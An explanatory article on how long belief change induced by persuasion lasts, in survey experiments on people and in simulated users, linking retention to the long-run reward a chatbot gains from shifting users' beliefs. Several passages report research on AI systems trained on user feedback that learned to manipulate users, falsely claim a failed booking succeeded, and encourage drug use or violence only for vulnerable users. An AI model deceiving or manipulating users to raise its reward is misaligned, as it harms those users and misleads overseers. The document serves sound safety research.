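# How long induced belief change lasts in people and in simulated users

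## Persuasion experiments, simulated users and the incentive to change beliefs

Research on persuasion measures how much a message or conversation changes what people believe, and how much of that change remains later. Suppose a person tells a chatbot how strongly they agree with a policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. After they discuss the policy for ten minutes, the person's agreement is 10 points higher than it would have been without the conversation. Survey experiments on people can measure how much of that increase remains a week later. If the company behind the chatbot trains it on that person's ratings, the survey result is also needed to calculate how much reward the system gains from the remaining change.

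A ten-point change in opinion is realistic. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues, and the average condition moved opinion by 9.4 points. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used newer models and measured a change of 12.9 points immediately after the conversation. The change among the same people was 1.9 points five to ten months later.

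### How a persuasion experiment works

Participants first rate their agreement with a statement. A computer then randomly assigns each participant to a treatment group, which talks with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, or to a control group, which has no persuasive conversation. Everyone then rates the statement again. The effect is the treatment group's mean final rating minus the control group's, in percentage points.

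Induced belief change is the difference in a belief or attitude that the conversation caused, measured against the control group. Suppose the treatment and control groups both start at a mean of 45, and the treatment group ends at 57 and the control group at 47. The treatment group moved 12 points but would have moved 2 anyway, so the induced belief change is 10 points.

Random assignment is the main reason the difference between the groups can be attributed to the conversation. If participants chose their own conversation, people who were already coming to support the policy might choose the persuasive one, and that shift would be counted as the chatbot's effect. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average before the conversation starts, so a difference at the end comes from either the conversation or chance, and a large sample makes a large chance difference unlikely.

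Researchers often give the control group a conversation too, but on a neutral subject. *DeliberationBench* (2026), an experiment on how chatbots influence views of policy proposals, randomly assigned 75 percent of participants to a chatbot conversation about a proposal and 25 percent to one about travel. Six of the twelve topics concerned how people interact with chatbots, so using a chatbot could plausibly have changed someone's answers by itself. A control group that only waited would not have accounted for that effect. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) likewise used the same interface for everyone and had the control group discuss topics such as recycling or artificial sweeteners.

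Researchers collect the first rating because adjusting for where each person started makes the estimate less noisy, and because it shows whom the conversation moved, though the subtraction can be done without it. The 9.4 points in the 2025 experiments is an average over all participants. Among those who initially disagreed with the statement, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an average of 15.2 points.

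All these figures describe groups. No experiment can establish that a particular person moved by 10 points, because nobody can observe what that person would have thought without the conversation. The returning user in the opening case therefore represents an average. To find out how much of the change remains after a week, researchers survey the same participants again, which is called a follow-up, and do the same subtraction on the new ratings.

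### Why changing the user can raise the reward

Developers train many chatbots by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a score called the reward. The policy is the rule for choosing an action in each situation, and a chatbot's actions are its replies. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward. In the textbook setting, the designer knows the reward function in advance. With human feedback, the training process has to learn it from people's judgements, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains.

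The people who rate a model's responses can be paid annotators or ordinary users who press thumbs up or thumbs down. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists reasons user ratings appeal to companies: they cost nothing to collect, track satisfaction, and allow the system to adapt to each user.

Three more terms say which rewards count. An episode is one run of the interaction from a starting state to an end; Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, give plays of a game and trips through a maze as examples. For a chatbot, an episode might be one conversation or a whole series of sessions with the same user. The horizon, H, is the number of sessions whose reward counts in training. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1, the weight that each later session keeps relative to the one before.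 If $r_1$ is the reward from the first session, $r_2$ from the second and so on, training aims to maximise the expected value of

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{H-1} r_H.$$

With γ = 0.9, the second session counts 0.9 times as much as the first, the third 0.81 times as much and the tenth about 0.39 times as much. With H = 1, only the present session counts.

A rating depends on both the reply and the person judging it, and a reply can change that person. The sum G does not distinguish higher ratings for better answers from higher ratings by a changed user. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the consequence with a system that can either expose a user called Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes such content at first, so the first exposure earns a reward of −100, but it also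 turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further exposure at +100. Influencing him therefore loses reward over one step and breaks even over two. Over any longer horizon, the policy with the highest total reward always influences him.

This example assumes that Bob's new outlook lasts until the next step, when it earns the +100. If it wore off before then, each exposure would reduce the reward by another 100, and no horizon would be long enough to make the influence worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues also prove, more generally, that if a system can move a user into a state that yields a higher average reward in the long run, a long enough horizon always creates an incentive to do so. The proof covers users who can never return to their old state. It gives only a sufficient condition, so it leaves open whether influence is worthwhile when beliefs fade.

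Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) say in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases the reward it receives during training. The system may still never exhibit the behaviour, for example because training stopped too early or used too little data. This section concerns the long-run manipulation incentive, which is the extra reward a system can expect in later sessions from changing a user's beliefs now, minus the reward it loses now by doing so.

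Plenty of bad behaviour is rewarded immediately and doesn't require a lasting belief. One of the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded, which earned it a better rating in the same session. Clickbait also brings an immediate reward, and a longer reward horizon can even discourage it, because the reader's later loss of trust then reduces the total reward. How long a belief lasts matters only for the part of the reward that comes from later sessions.

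That share can be large enough to affect what a system learns in training, at least in simulation. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a long-horizon recommender with one that maximised only immediate engagement. The long-horizon system scored higher on engagement, at 7.49 against 5.71, but it also moved users away from their initial preferences. Judged by those initial preferences, its recommendations scored −0.08 against 1.99. The researchers had built the simulation so that a system would act on the incentive to shift preferences, and they caution that not every real setting has that property.

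Whether such influence counts as manipulation depends on how it works. Persuasion can offer evidence and reasons that a person consciously weighs, whereas manipulation, as *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes it, often works covertly and exploits weaknesses in people's judgment. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) acknowledges that covertness is only a rough marker, and experiments can have features of both. In the petition study mentioned above, the researchers told the model to conceal that it was trying to persuade, but one of its strategies was to supply information about the petition. The incentive calculation applies to any induced change that raises later reward, so a sound argument that makes the user easier to please counts the same as a trick.

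### Why researchers use simulated users

To test on real people whether a chatbot learns to change its users, a developer would have to let it try whatever earns good ratings, over many rounds of new conversations with the latest version. Williams and colleagues write that this would be "very costly" and might raise ethical problems. Their own results with simulated users illustrate the ethical concern. Some of these users described a temptation to take drugs or commit violence and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, and it learned to do so. Even when only 2 percent of the users gave such ratings, the chatbot learned to identify them and behaved properly with the rest.

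Researchers have used simulated users, which are programs that respond to an AI system and give it feedback. A simulated user can be a set of equations or a language model playing a person. The simulated setting in which researchers train or test the system is called a testbed. Simulated experiments can be much larger than experiments on people. Williams and colleagues drew on about 128,000 distinct conversation openings, while the four experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues in 2026, large by the standards of research on people, produced 18,978 conversations. Simulation also saves time. People in the attitude follow-up of those four experiments returned a median of ten months after talking with the chatbot, whereas a program can skip to the next session immediately.

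Simulation also lets researchers read a user's internal state directly, which they cannot do with a real person. In their recommender study, Carroll and colleagues point out that real interactions show people's choices but never their true preferences, so researchers cannot check whether a method for detecting preference shifts is correct. Researchers can also run the same simulated user twice from the same starting point, once with the influence and once without it as a control. This gives them the individual comparison that a survey experiment cannot provide. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues defined influence as a departure from how the user would have developed if the system had done nothing. The recommender study approximates that case with random recommendations.

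Simulated users are useful only so far as they behave like people in the respects that matter, and there is reason for caution even in simpler tasks. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria do the retail tasks of a customer-service benchmark, where a language model normally plays the customer. The AI agent's measured success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Compared with real people, simulated customers made the agent look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. Buying and returning goods is very different from changing one's mind about a policy, so the result is not direct evidence about how long a simulated belief lasts, but it does show that a simulator can distort a measurement systematically.

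An example with invented figures shows how a simulated user can distort the chatbot's incentive to influence a user who returns after a week. Suppose the chatbot raises the user's agreement by 10 points, which lowers the first session's rating by 7 units because the user dislikes the pressure. Each point that remains in the second session adds one unit to that session's rating, γ is 0.9, and only these two sessions count. If a real person keeps 6 of the 10 points, the later gain is 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 units, so the influence produces a net loss of 1.6 units. If a simulated user keeps all 10 points, the later gain is 9 units, so the influence produces a net gain of 2. If the program instead resets the user to a fresh initial state, the later gain is zero and the net loss is 7 units.

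The chatbot is the same in all three cases, and only the user's memory differs. In a testbed, researchers choose how that memory works. They therefore need to establish whether simulated users keep a belief change for as long as people do and, if not, whether the mismatch is large enough to alter the incentive they measure.

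## How lasting a belief change is: definition, measurement and decay curves

To compare people with simulated users, researchers need a number that means the same thing for both. The share of the original effect that remains after a given time will serve. This share is the retention, R(t), where t is the time since the conversation:

$$R(t) = \frac{\bar{Y}_T(t) - \bar{Y}_C(t)}{\bar{Y}_T(0) - \bar{Y}_C(0)}$$

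$\bar{Y}_T$ and $\bar{Y}_C$ are the mean ratings of the treatment and control groups, and time 0 is just after the conversation. Both differences have to come from the same respondents. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* (Coppock, 2017) calls this ratio persistence and uses it to summarise 18 experiments on political opinion.

In the earlier example, the treatment group went from 45 to 57 and the control group from 45 to 47. Suppose that a week later they are at 54 and 48. The effect has fallen from 10 points to 6, so R is 0.6 at one week. Looking only at the treatment group would suggest that 75 percent remained, since it kept 9 points of its 12-point rise, but that figure ignores the control group's 3-point rise over the same period.

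Many researchers have instead classified an effect as persistent only if it is still statistically significant at follow-up. Coppock measures R, the share of the initial effect that remains, because significance depends heavily on sample size. He cites an experiment by Druckman and Nelson in which describing a bill in terms of special interests raised support for it by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale. Ten days later the effect was 0.41 points, but only about half the participants had returned, and the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from either zero or 0.71. Researchers using a significance test would conclude that the effect did not persist, even though the best estimate of R is 0.58, with a wide margin of error.

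### Perseverance, sleeper effects and memory

Belief perseverance is the tendency to keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was false. In three experiments, Thorson found that negative political information continued to shape attitudes after a correction had discredited it, even when the correction came immediately. She calls these lingering effects "belief echoes". Perseverance differs from retention, which is how much of a belief change survives the passage of time, and either can be high while the other is low. For example, a voter might think slightly less of a candidate after hearing a rumour and its correction within one minute, then forget both by the weekend, while another might hold a false belief for a year and drop it on first hearing the facts.

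The sleeper effect is a persuasive effect that grows with time. According to Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, it usually involves a message that comes with a reason to discount it, such as an untrustworthy source, and people are less persuaded at first than later. One explanation is that they forget the reason for doubt sooner than the argument. In Kumkale and Albarracín's meta-analysis, the increase appeared when both the arguments and the reason for doubt had a strong initial impact. *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) acknowledges that researchers have found the effect very hard to produce or repeat.

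R can be above 1 because of a sleeper effect or by chance. Coppock cites an experiment by Lecheler and de Vreese on whether Bulgaria and Romania should join the EU, in which the effect was 1.1 points immediately, 0.93 after a day, 1.35 after a week and 0.81 after two weeks. R was therefore 0.85, then 1.23, then 0.74. With only the one-week follow-up, the effect would have appeared to grow. If the immediate effect is close to zero, as in a classic sleeper experiment, R is useless, and it is better to report the immediate and later effects separately.

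Retention also differs from remembering the message, so a memory test is a poor substitute for asking about the belief again. *How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two ways of forming an opinion. Some people form one only when asked, from whatever they can recall, so a message affects them only as long as they remember it. Others update a running judgement as they listen and store only the judgement, which can outlast their memory of the details. As evidence of the second, the paper describes an experiment by Milton Lodge and colleagues in which people read the positions of fictitious candidates and evaluated the candidates after a delay. The evaluations matched the full set of positions people had read better than the positions they could still recall. But when another researcher spread the same kind of information over several weeks, the latest week's item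 dominated people's evaluations.

### What can distort a follow-up

If the participants who return for a follow-up were also the easiest to persuade, dividing their follow-up effect by everyone's immediate effect overstates how much of the change lasted. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot argued against conspiracy theories about the 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life and, in a second experiment, the 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk. In the Trump experiment, the immediate reduction in belief was 7.5 points over everyone, 9.1 among people who later returned and 4.6 among those who did not, though that gap between the two groups could be chance. If a follow-up had found 4.5 points remaining, dividing by 7.5 would give an R of 0.60, and dividing by the returners' own 9.1 would give 0.49.

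Using the same respondents in both differences fixes that mismatch, but the treatment may still affect who returns. If it does, the returning groups are no longer alike on average, as random assignment had made them. Coppock assumes that group assignment doesn't affect whether any participant returns, and his estimates describe only people who would return in either group. The assumption can fail even when few people leave. In *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, Tappin and Hewitt told Americans where Donald Trump and Barack Obama stood on various policies and surveyed them again three days later. About 91 percent returned. But on foreign aid, 63 people who had not seen the politicians' positions left after the treatment began, compared with 29 who had seen them. Tappin and Hewitt reran the analysis without that issue and got substantially the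 same result.

Costello and colleagues tried two corrections for dropout on a scale of general conspiracy beliefs, which they measured about a month after the Kirk experiment. The first gives more weight to returners who resemble the people who dropped out. It reduced the estimated effect from 3.3 points to 2.3, which is no longer distinguishable from zero. It can adjust only for characteristics that the researchers recorded. The second, known as Lee bounds, corrects for the difference in return rates, which were 85.7 percent in the chatbot group and 81.6 percent among the controls. The researchers recalculated the effect after removing the surplus 4.7 percent of the chatbot group's returners, taking either those with the highest ratings or those with the lowest. This put the effect between 1.1 and 5.7 points, before allowing for sampling error. The method assumes that the treatment did not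 make some people more likely to return and others less likely.

Even if every participant returns, R is a ratio of two noisy estimates. Suppose the immediate effect is 10 points, the later effect is 4, and each could easily be off by a point. R is then roughly 0.3 to 0.5. Now suppose the effects are 2 and 0.8, with the same errors. R is again 0.4, but if chance had put the immediate estimate at 0.5, R would have been 1.6, and at −0.5 it would have been −1.6. Coppock estimates the uncertainty with a bootstrap, redrawing the participants at random many times and recalculating R each time. For newspaper opinion articles, he obtains 0.52 with a standard error of 0.03. For an experiment that reminded people of their ethnic or national identity, he obtains 0.99 with a standard error of 1.14, which is too imprecise to distinguish complete fading from no fading.

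If researchers recontact participants only after an unusually large first effect, chance has probably inflated that effect, which is the denominator of R, so R will tend to be too low. Coppock chose several experiments because their original effects were large, but he reran them and used the new immediate effects.

People may also repeat an earlier answer to be consistent, such as choosing 57 because they remember choosing it last week, and giving the first answer may itself fix an opinion that would otherwise have faded. Tappin and Hewitt tested this by randomly assigning some participants to give their opinions in both surveys and others to give them only in the second. Because the assignment was random, they could use the immediate effect among people who answered twice as an estimate for those who answered once. They had expected the effect to last better among people who answered twice,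 but found no evidence of it, and about half the original effect remained after three days. In some of his experiments, Coppock varied the layout of the answer options between surveys to make simple repetition harder, and it made a negligible difference. These tests are reassuring for short surveys about policy, but less informative about a conversation in which someone argues for a position at length and then commits to a number.

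Experimenters usually end with a debriefing, in which they explain the study's purpose and correct any falsehoods. If they debrief participants before the follow-up, the later survey measures the effects of both the delay and the debriefing, so R may understate how long the change would have lasted on its own. Costello and colleagues debriefed participants briefly at the end of the first session, one to two months before the follow-up. Tappin and Hewitt used no deception and had no need to debrief. Delaying the debriefing is hardest to justify when the message is false, because participants would stay misinformed for months. But if researchers correct the falsehood first, the follow-up measures how well the belief survives correction (perseverance) as much as how well it lasts over time (retention).

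### Why a regression on immediate change is not a causal estimate

Some researchers estimate persistence without comparing the groups at follow-up. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, introduced a regression that Costello and colleagues also use. Let $y_0$ be a person's rating before the conversation, $y_1$ the rating just after it and $y_2$ the rating at follow-up. The model is

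$$y_2 - y_0 = b_1 (y_1 - y_0) + b_2\, y_0 + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. The slope $b_1$ looks like retention: if it is 0.3, people who moved 10 points further at first were, on average, 3 points further along later.

This equation pools everyone and compares people who changed a lot with people who changed a little, who may differ in other ways that also affect the later rating. Random assignment does not rule this out, because it determined only who talked with the chatbot, which the equation does not include. Costello and colleagues acknowledge this and call their results suggestive, but they point out that only a few minutes separated the first two ratings, which left little time for an outside influence to alter the second rating and the follow-up but not the first.

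That argument doesn't deal with error in the ratings themselves. Suppose that nobody's belief ever changes, and that each rating is a fixed opinion plus a random error, since people rarely put a slider in exactly the same place twice. Someone whose second rating is higher than the first probably has a somewhat higher opinion than the first rating indicated, so the third rating will tend to be higher too. If the fixed opinions have variance V across people and the errors have variance N, the slope works out at

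$$b_1 = \frac{V}{2V + N}.$$

With V four times as large as N, $b_1$ is 4/9, or 0.44, although no belief has moved.

The slopes in the Kirk experiment leave this possibility open. For general conspiracy beliefs, the slope was 0.19 in the chatbot group and 0.20 in the control group, although the control estimate is imprecise. Costello and colleagues expected the slopes to be similar because they thought any change carries forward at about the same rate whatever caused it. Rating error could also make them similar. The follow-up covered beliefs other than the one the chatbot had discussed, so these slopes measure carry-over between beliefs and would not be values of R(t) even if they were causal.

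Comparing the groups as assigned gives a causal estimate, provided drop-out has not biased it, but it needs far more data. On conspiracy theories about a later church shooting, the regression slope was 0.12 and statistically significant, while the difference between the assigned groups was 0.5 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a 3.3-point reduction to a 2.4-point increase. The two results are compatible, because 12 percent of an immediate effect of about 6 points is less than one point, too small for the group comparison to detect.

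### Three decay curves

One follow-up gives R at one moment. To know how much of a belief change remains at every later session, a modeller has to assume a curve. The simplest is exponential decay, in which the effect loses the same fraction in every equal stretch of time:

$$R(t) = e^{-\lambda t}.$$

If sessions are weekly and λ is measured per week, the per-session retention ρ is $e^{-\lambda}$, and R after n weeks is $\rho^n$. The half-life is $\ln 2 / \lambda$ weeks, no matter when one starts counting.

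A power law falls quickly at first and then ever more slowly:

$$R(t) = \left(1 + \frac{t}{s}\right)^{-d}.$$

Here, s sets the time scale and d the steepness. Each halving of R takes longer than the one before, so R has no constant half-life, but it still approaches zero.

With an exponential curve that has a floor, a share f of the effect never fades over the period observed and the rest fades exponentially:

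$$R(t) = f + (1 - f)\, e^{-\lambda t}.$$

The choice of curve can greatly change the estimate of how long an effect lasts. Hill and colleagues fitted several curves to interviews with about 12,000 voters and records of television advertising before the 2000 US presidential election. The half-life of an advertisement's effect was 11 days with an exponential curve and 2 days with a power law, although both fitted the data almost equally well. They put more trust in curves with a steep early fall, because a simpler comparison of recent and older advertisements had shown the same pattern. They interviewed different people each day and did not assign the advertising at random, so their curves are not direct estimates of R(t), but the choice of curve would matter just as much in a panel that reinterviewed the same people.

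Coppock's newspaper experiment surveyed the same people a third time, and its results resemble decay to a floor. The effect was 52 percent of its initial size after 10 days and 50 percent after 30. Exponential decay to zero, fitted to the 10-day figure, would have left 14 percent at 30 days. The effect may not have stayed at that level for a year, since a very slow decline would look just as flat over twenty days.

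### An illustrative fit to two points

The following example combines two studies that were not designed to be combined. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained after one month, and the midpoint gives R = 0.39. Their 2026 experiments give R ≈ 0.14 at ten months. The chatbots, issues and participants differed, so the resulting curve does not describe any actual group of people, but it shows how far two measurements can narrow the choice of decay curve.

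An exponential through the one-month point has a weekly retention of $0.39^{1/4.35}$, or about 0.805, since a month is about 4.35 weeks. After ten months it leaves $0.39^{10}$, or about 0.008 percent, of the original effect. The measured value is more than a thousand times larger, so a pure exponential cannot fit both points.

Adding a floor of 0.14 repairs this. At one month the fading part must supply the remaining 0.25 out of an initial 0.86, or 29 percent of its starting size, which requires a weekly factor of $0.29^{1/4.35}$, about 0.753. By ten months the fading part has all but vanished and R is 0.14, as required. But a power law with s = 0.68 weeks and d = 0.47 also passes through both points, with no floor at all. The curves disagree at the times when nobody measured:

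| Time since the conversation | Exponential | Exponential with floor | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 81% | 79% | 65% |
| 1 month | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| 3 months | 6% | 16% | 24% |
| 10 months | under 0.01% | 14% | 14% |
| 2 years | practically 0 | 14% | 9% |

Under this power law, the effect halves in about 16 days and takes roughly 70 more to halve again. A single per-session retention rate cannot describe either this curve or the curve with a floor, because in both, the share of the effect that survives from one week to the next rises towards 100 percent. For the power law, that share is 65 percent in the first week and 80 percent in the second.

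More follow-ups would help distinguish the power law from the curve with a floor, especially if some were early. For a 10-point effect, the two curves differ by about 1.3 points after one week but only 0.8 after three months. An early survey would therefore separate them more easily than a later one of the same size, even though the later effect is the one of interest.

### Average and individual retention

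If a conversation moved everyone by 10 points and R is later 0.14, the average remaining effect is 1.4 points. Everyone could have kept 1.4 points, or 14 percent of people could have kept all 10 while the rest returned to where they would have been without the conversation. The curve with a floor is also consistent with both explanations, since the floor could come from a small permanent change in each person or from a minority who stay persuaded while the majority's change fades to nothing.

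In an extreme case described by Coppock, a treatment has an effect of 1 immediately and 0 later on half of a sample, and 0 immediately and 1 later on the other half. The average later effect is 100 percent of the average immediate effect, although nobody retained anything. This ratio of averages equals the average of the individual ratios only under special conditions, such as when the immediate effect is the same for everyone. Researchers cannot check those conditions directly because they can measure effects only for groups.

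Some evidence suggests that people differ in how long their opinions stay changed. Hill and colleagues cite an experiment by Chong and Druckman on attitudes to urban growth, in which most people's opinion change had largely decayed after 21 days, but the few participants most disposed to think arguments through kept theirs. This supports a mixture of lasting and fleeting change, although the result for each type of person is again an average. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion*, a panel study on climate change, describes its result after eight weeks as 6 to 8 percent of "individuals remaining persuaded". A difference between groups cannot by itself show how many people stayed persuaded, since some may have moved towards the message while others moved away.

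Follow-up ratings vary only slightly more when a few people keep the whole shift than when many people keep a little of it. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and a random 14 percent of people keep a 10-point shift, the standard deviation rises to about 25.2, whereas it stays at 25 if everyone keeps 1.4 points.

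## Evidence that most persuasion fades

Most follow-up surveys find that the average effect of a persuasive message shrinks quickly. About half of it usually remains after a few days to two weeks. In one follow-up of AI conversations, about a seventh of the effect remained after a median of ten months.

Coppock lists several possible reasons why persuasion fades. People may forget the information that moved them, or hear the opposing argument in the following days. They may also have told the researchers what the researchers seemed to want to hear, and stopped when they no longer felt pressure to do so. In that case, part of the immediate effect was never a change of belief, so more of the real belief change would last than R suggests.

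### Campaign advertising

Hill and colleagues found that most of the effect of television advertising in the 2000 US presidential race disappeared quickly, but some of it lasted at least six weeks. The pattern was similar in survey answers and county-level votes. The votes are useful evidence because people casting a secret ballot have no reason to try to please a researcher.

Hill and colleagues also studied the subnational elections of 2006, where advertising moved voters more at first but the effect faded faster and more completely. A large immediate effect therefore does not guarantee a lasting one. Neither set of estimates comes from a randomised experiment.

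### Party cues and short texts

A party cue tells people where a party or its leaders stand on an issue. Tappin and Hewitt tested the effect of showing people Donald Trump's and Barack Obama's positions on five policies, including single-payer healthcare and a congressional audit of the Federal Reserve. Seeing both positions moved participants' opinions towards their own party by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Three days later, 48 percent of the effect remained among the 773 people who completed both surveys.

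The 95 percent interval for retention runs from 10 to 84 percent, so the effect could have faded almost completely, very little, or anywhere in between. Retention looked similar on all five policies, but the statistical model pulled the five estimates towards one another, which would hide moderate differences. Tappin and Hewitt chose issues on which earlier research had found sizeable cue effects, to make any persistence easier to detect.

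Coppock covered a wider range of messages in 18 experiments, 14 of which repeated other researchers' work. Together they contained 60 comparisons between a treatment and a control group. Participants usually spent 5 to 10 minutes on the first survey, then answered the outcome questions again about ten days later. On average, 44 percent of the effect remained, with a standard error of 2 percentage points.

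That small standard error applies to the average and is little help in predicting how much of the next message's effect will last. Estimates for single experiments ranged from about zero, for a gun-control question framed in different ways, to 93 percent, for research evidence on whether capital punishment deters crime. This range excludes an experiment that reminded people of their ethnic or national identity, because its estimate of 99 percent is too imprecise to be useful. The average also gives more weight to more precise experiments, and judging by the published standard errors, two experiments supply nearly two thirds of the weight. In one, which used newspaper opinion articles, 52 percent of the effect remained. In the other, which told people what economists think, 15 percent remained.

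Coppock expected retention to depend on how a message works. He expected effects to fade most when a message only reminds people of something they already know, such as their ethnic identity. Effects might last somewhat longer when a message connects an existing value to a new issue, and he expected the effects of new information to last longest. On average, 18 percent of the initial effect remained in experiments where he predicted weak persistence, 34 percent where he predicted moderate persistence and 58 percent where he predicted strong persistence.

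The evidence for this ranking is weaker for the strong group. Coppock registered his predictions in advance for ten experiments, but none of them was in that group. For one experiment in the group, on the Patriot Act, he already knew that the original study had found a lasting effect. Averaging only the ten registered experiments gives about 18 percent for the weak group and 35 percent for the moderate group, so the moderate group still ranks above the weak one.

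The size of the immediate effect did not predict how much of it would last. The kind of participant may have mattered. Coppock ran three of the experiments twice, once with workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and once with a nationally representative sample. In the experiment on free trade, 49 percent of the effect lasted among the online workers and 12 percent in the national sample. In the one on conservative arguments about government spending, the figures were 60 and 21 percent. In the third, on political polarisation, slightly more of the effect lasted in the national sample. The two large gaps are at the edge of what chance could produce, but 15 of the 18 experiments used Mechanical Turk, so the overall average may somewhat overstate how much of the effect would last in the general public.

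One of the 18 experiments tested party cues and found that −3 percent of the effect remained after ten days, compared with 48 percent after three days in Tappin and Hewitt's study. Tappin and Hewitt suggest that cue effects might last beyond three days and disappear by the tenth. They also point out that Coppock's cues had a much smaller immediate effect, and that their survey included photographs of the politicians. The two results may not conflict, because Coppock's estimate has a standard error of 48 percentage points and so cannot rule out that half the effect remained.

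### Partisan news

Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, ran two experiments in July 2021 using news from Fox News, a conservative American channel, and MSNBC, a liberal one. Participants read or watched an MSNBC item in favour of breaking up large technology companies, a Fox item against it, or an item about food. They then chose which of nine companies the government should break up, and chose again about a week later.

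In the video experiment, the MSNBC clip raised the number of companies by 0.49 at first and by 0.23 a week later, so about 47 percent of the effect remained. The Fox clip lowered the number by 0.31 at first and by 0.11 a week later, so about 37 percent remained, though the later estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

The text experiment gave less consistent results. The Fox articles lowered the number by 0.21, but a week later the effect was close to zero. The MSNBC articles raised it by 0.17 immediately and by 0.24 at follow-up, a retention of about 140 percent. Chance is a more plausible explanation than growth, because the confidence intervals of the two estimates overlap almost entirely. Dropout was also heavy, with only 1,487 of 3,816 participants returning in the text experiment and 1,830 of 3,367 in the video experiment. Baum and colleagues found no systematic link between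 dropout and the item participants were assigned.

They conclude that partisan media can have persistent effects even after a single exposure. Their data support some persistence at one week, but are equally compatible with a loss of about half the effect, which is what other researchers have found.

### Fact-checks and a corrected result

A fact-check tries to change a belief about a specific claim by supplying new information, so Coppock's theory would predict that much of its effect lasts. During the 2020 US election season, Coppock and co-authors ran eight panel experiments testing fact-checks on 17,629 participants. In their published article, they reported that 66 percent of the effect on beliefs remained after one week and 50 percent after more than two weeks.

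*Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* corrects both figures, to 48.9 and 34.3 percent. The original figures came from an earlier version of the analysis, and nobody had updated them in the text. Because of a separate copying error in the code, a calculation for the third survey used answers from the second. That calculation was the article's only statistical support for the claim that effects lasted beyond two weeks.

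The corrected one-week effect is distinguishable from zero, but the later one isn't. The 95 percent interval for the share retained at the later measurement runs from −7 to 76 percent, so after the first week the effect could have disappeared, faded partly, or not faded at all.

Only six of the 24 issues had a third survey. Fact-checks on five of the six had a clear immediate effect, and one still had a clear effect more than two weeks later. That fact-check concerned the claim that Donald Trump had said "Good" to the separation of children from their families, and its effect hardly faded. Two of the other five estimates pointed in the wrong direction. The errata's conclusion that one correction survived and the rest did not goes slightly too far, since an effect that is too imprecise to detect may still exist. But the pooled 34.3 percent averages one durable effect with five that were small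 or absent, so it describes none of the six issues well and would mislead a modeller who used it as the retention of a typical fact-check.

The errata also correct the effect of fact-checks on attitudes towards the people and institutions that the claims were about, from less than a quarter of a point to 0.80 points. Factual beliefs still moved about thirteen times as far, so a retention figure for a factual belief may not apply to the opinion that the fact was meant to change.

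### Conversations with AI

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a safety report on a model that could hold spoken conversations, describes an early follow-up that is now mainly of historical interest. When OpenAI surveyed people again one week after they talked with the model, the effect on their opinions was close to zero.

Text conversations with GPT-4o had more lasting effects in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. One month later, 36 percent of the effect remained for conversations on ten political issues, and 42 percent for a second set on a much broader range. Both remaining effects were clearly distinguishable from zero. The researchers compared the same people's answers at both times and debriefed them at the end of the first session, so the remaining effect had outlasted the debriefing.

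The follow-up covered only GPT-4o and only the first of the three experiments. It cannot show whether the effects of the most persuasive combinations of model and prompt, which moved opinion by 15.9 points, lasted equally well.

The longest follow-up comes from the 2026 experiments, in which Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders. The humans included ordinary online workers, winners of a persuasion tournament, elite competitive debaters and professional canvassers. Each conversation concerned one of ten British policy issues and typically lasted 14 minutes. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. In September 2026, the researchers invited everyone back, and 2,782 people from the three attitude experiments, roughly 69 percent of the original participants, answered again.

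The effect of the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95 percent interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI systems retained 14 percent of their effect and the humans 5 percent, but this is not good evidence that AI persuasion lasts longer, because the intervals overlap. Treating the immediate effects as exact, they are roughly 3 to 26 percent for AI and −15 to 26 percent for humans. There is firmer evidence from the direct comparison, in which people who had talked with an AI were still 1.5 points closer to its position than those who had talked with a human, with an interval from 0.5 to 2.4.

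Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI systems kept at least as large a share of their effect as the humans did. They had reason to expect the AI systems' effect to fade faster. The AI systems sent long messages almost instantly, which may have left people less opportunity to think critically, and older research suggests that opinions formed with less thought fade sooner.

The follow-up has some weaknesses. The researchers did not register it in advance, and the 14 percent figure combines delays of about ten months for two experiments and five months for the third. However, return rates were similar after AI and human conversations, and the AI's lead remained after two corrections for dropout.

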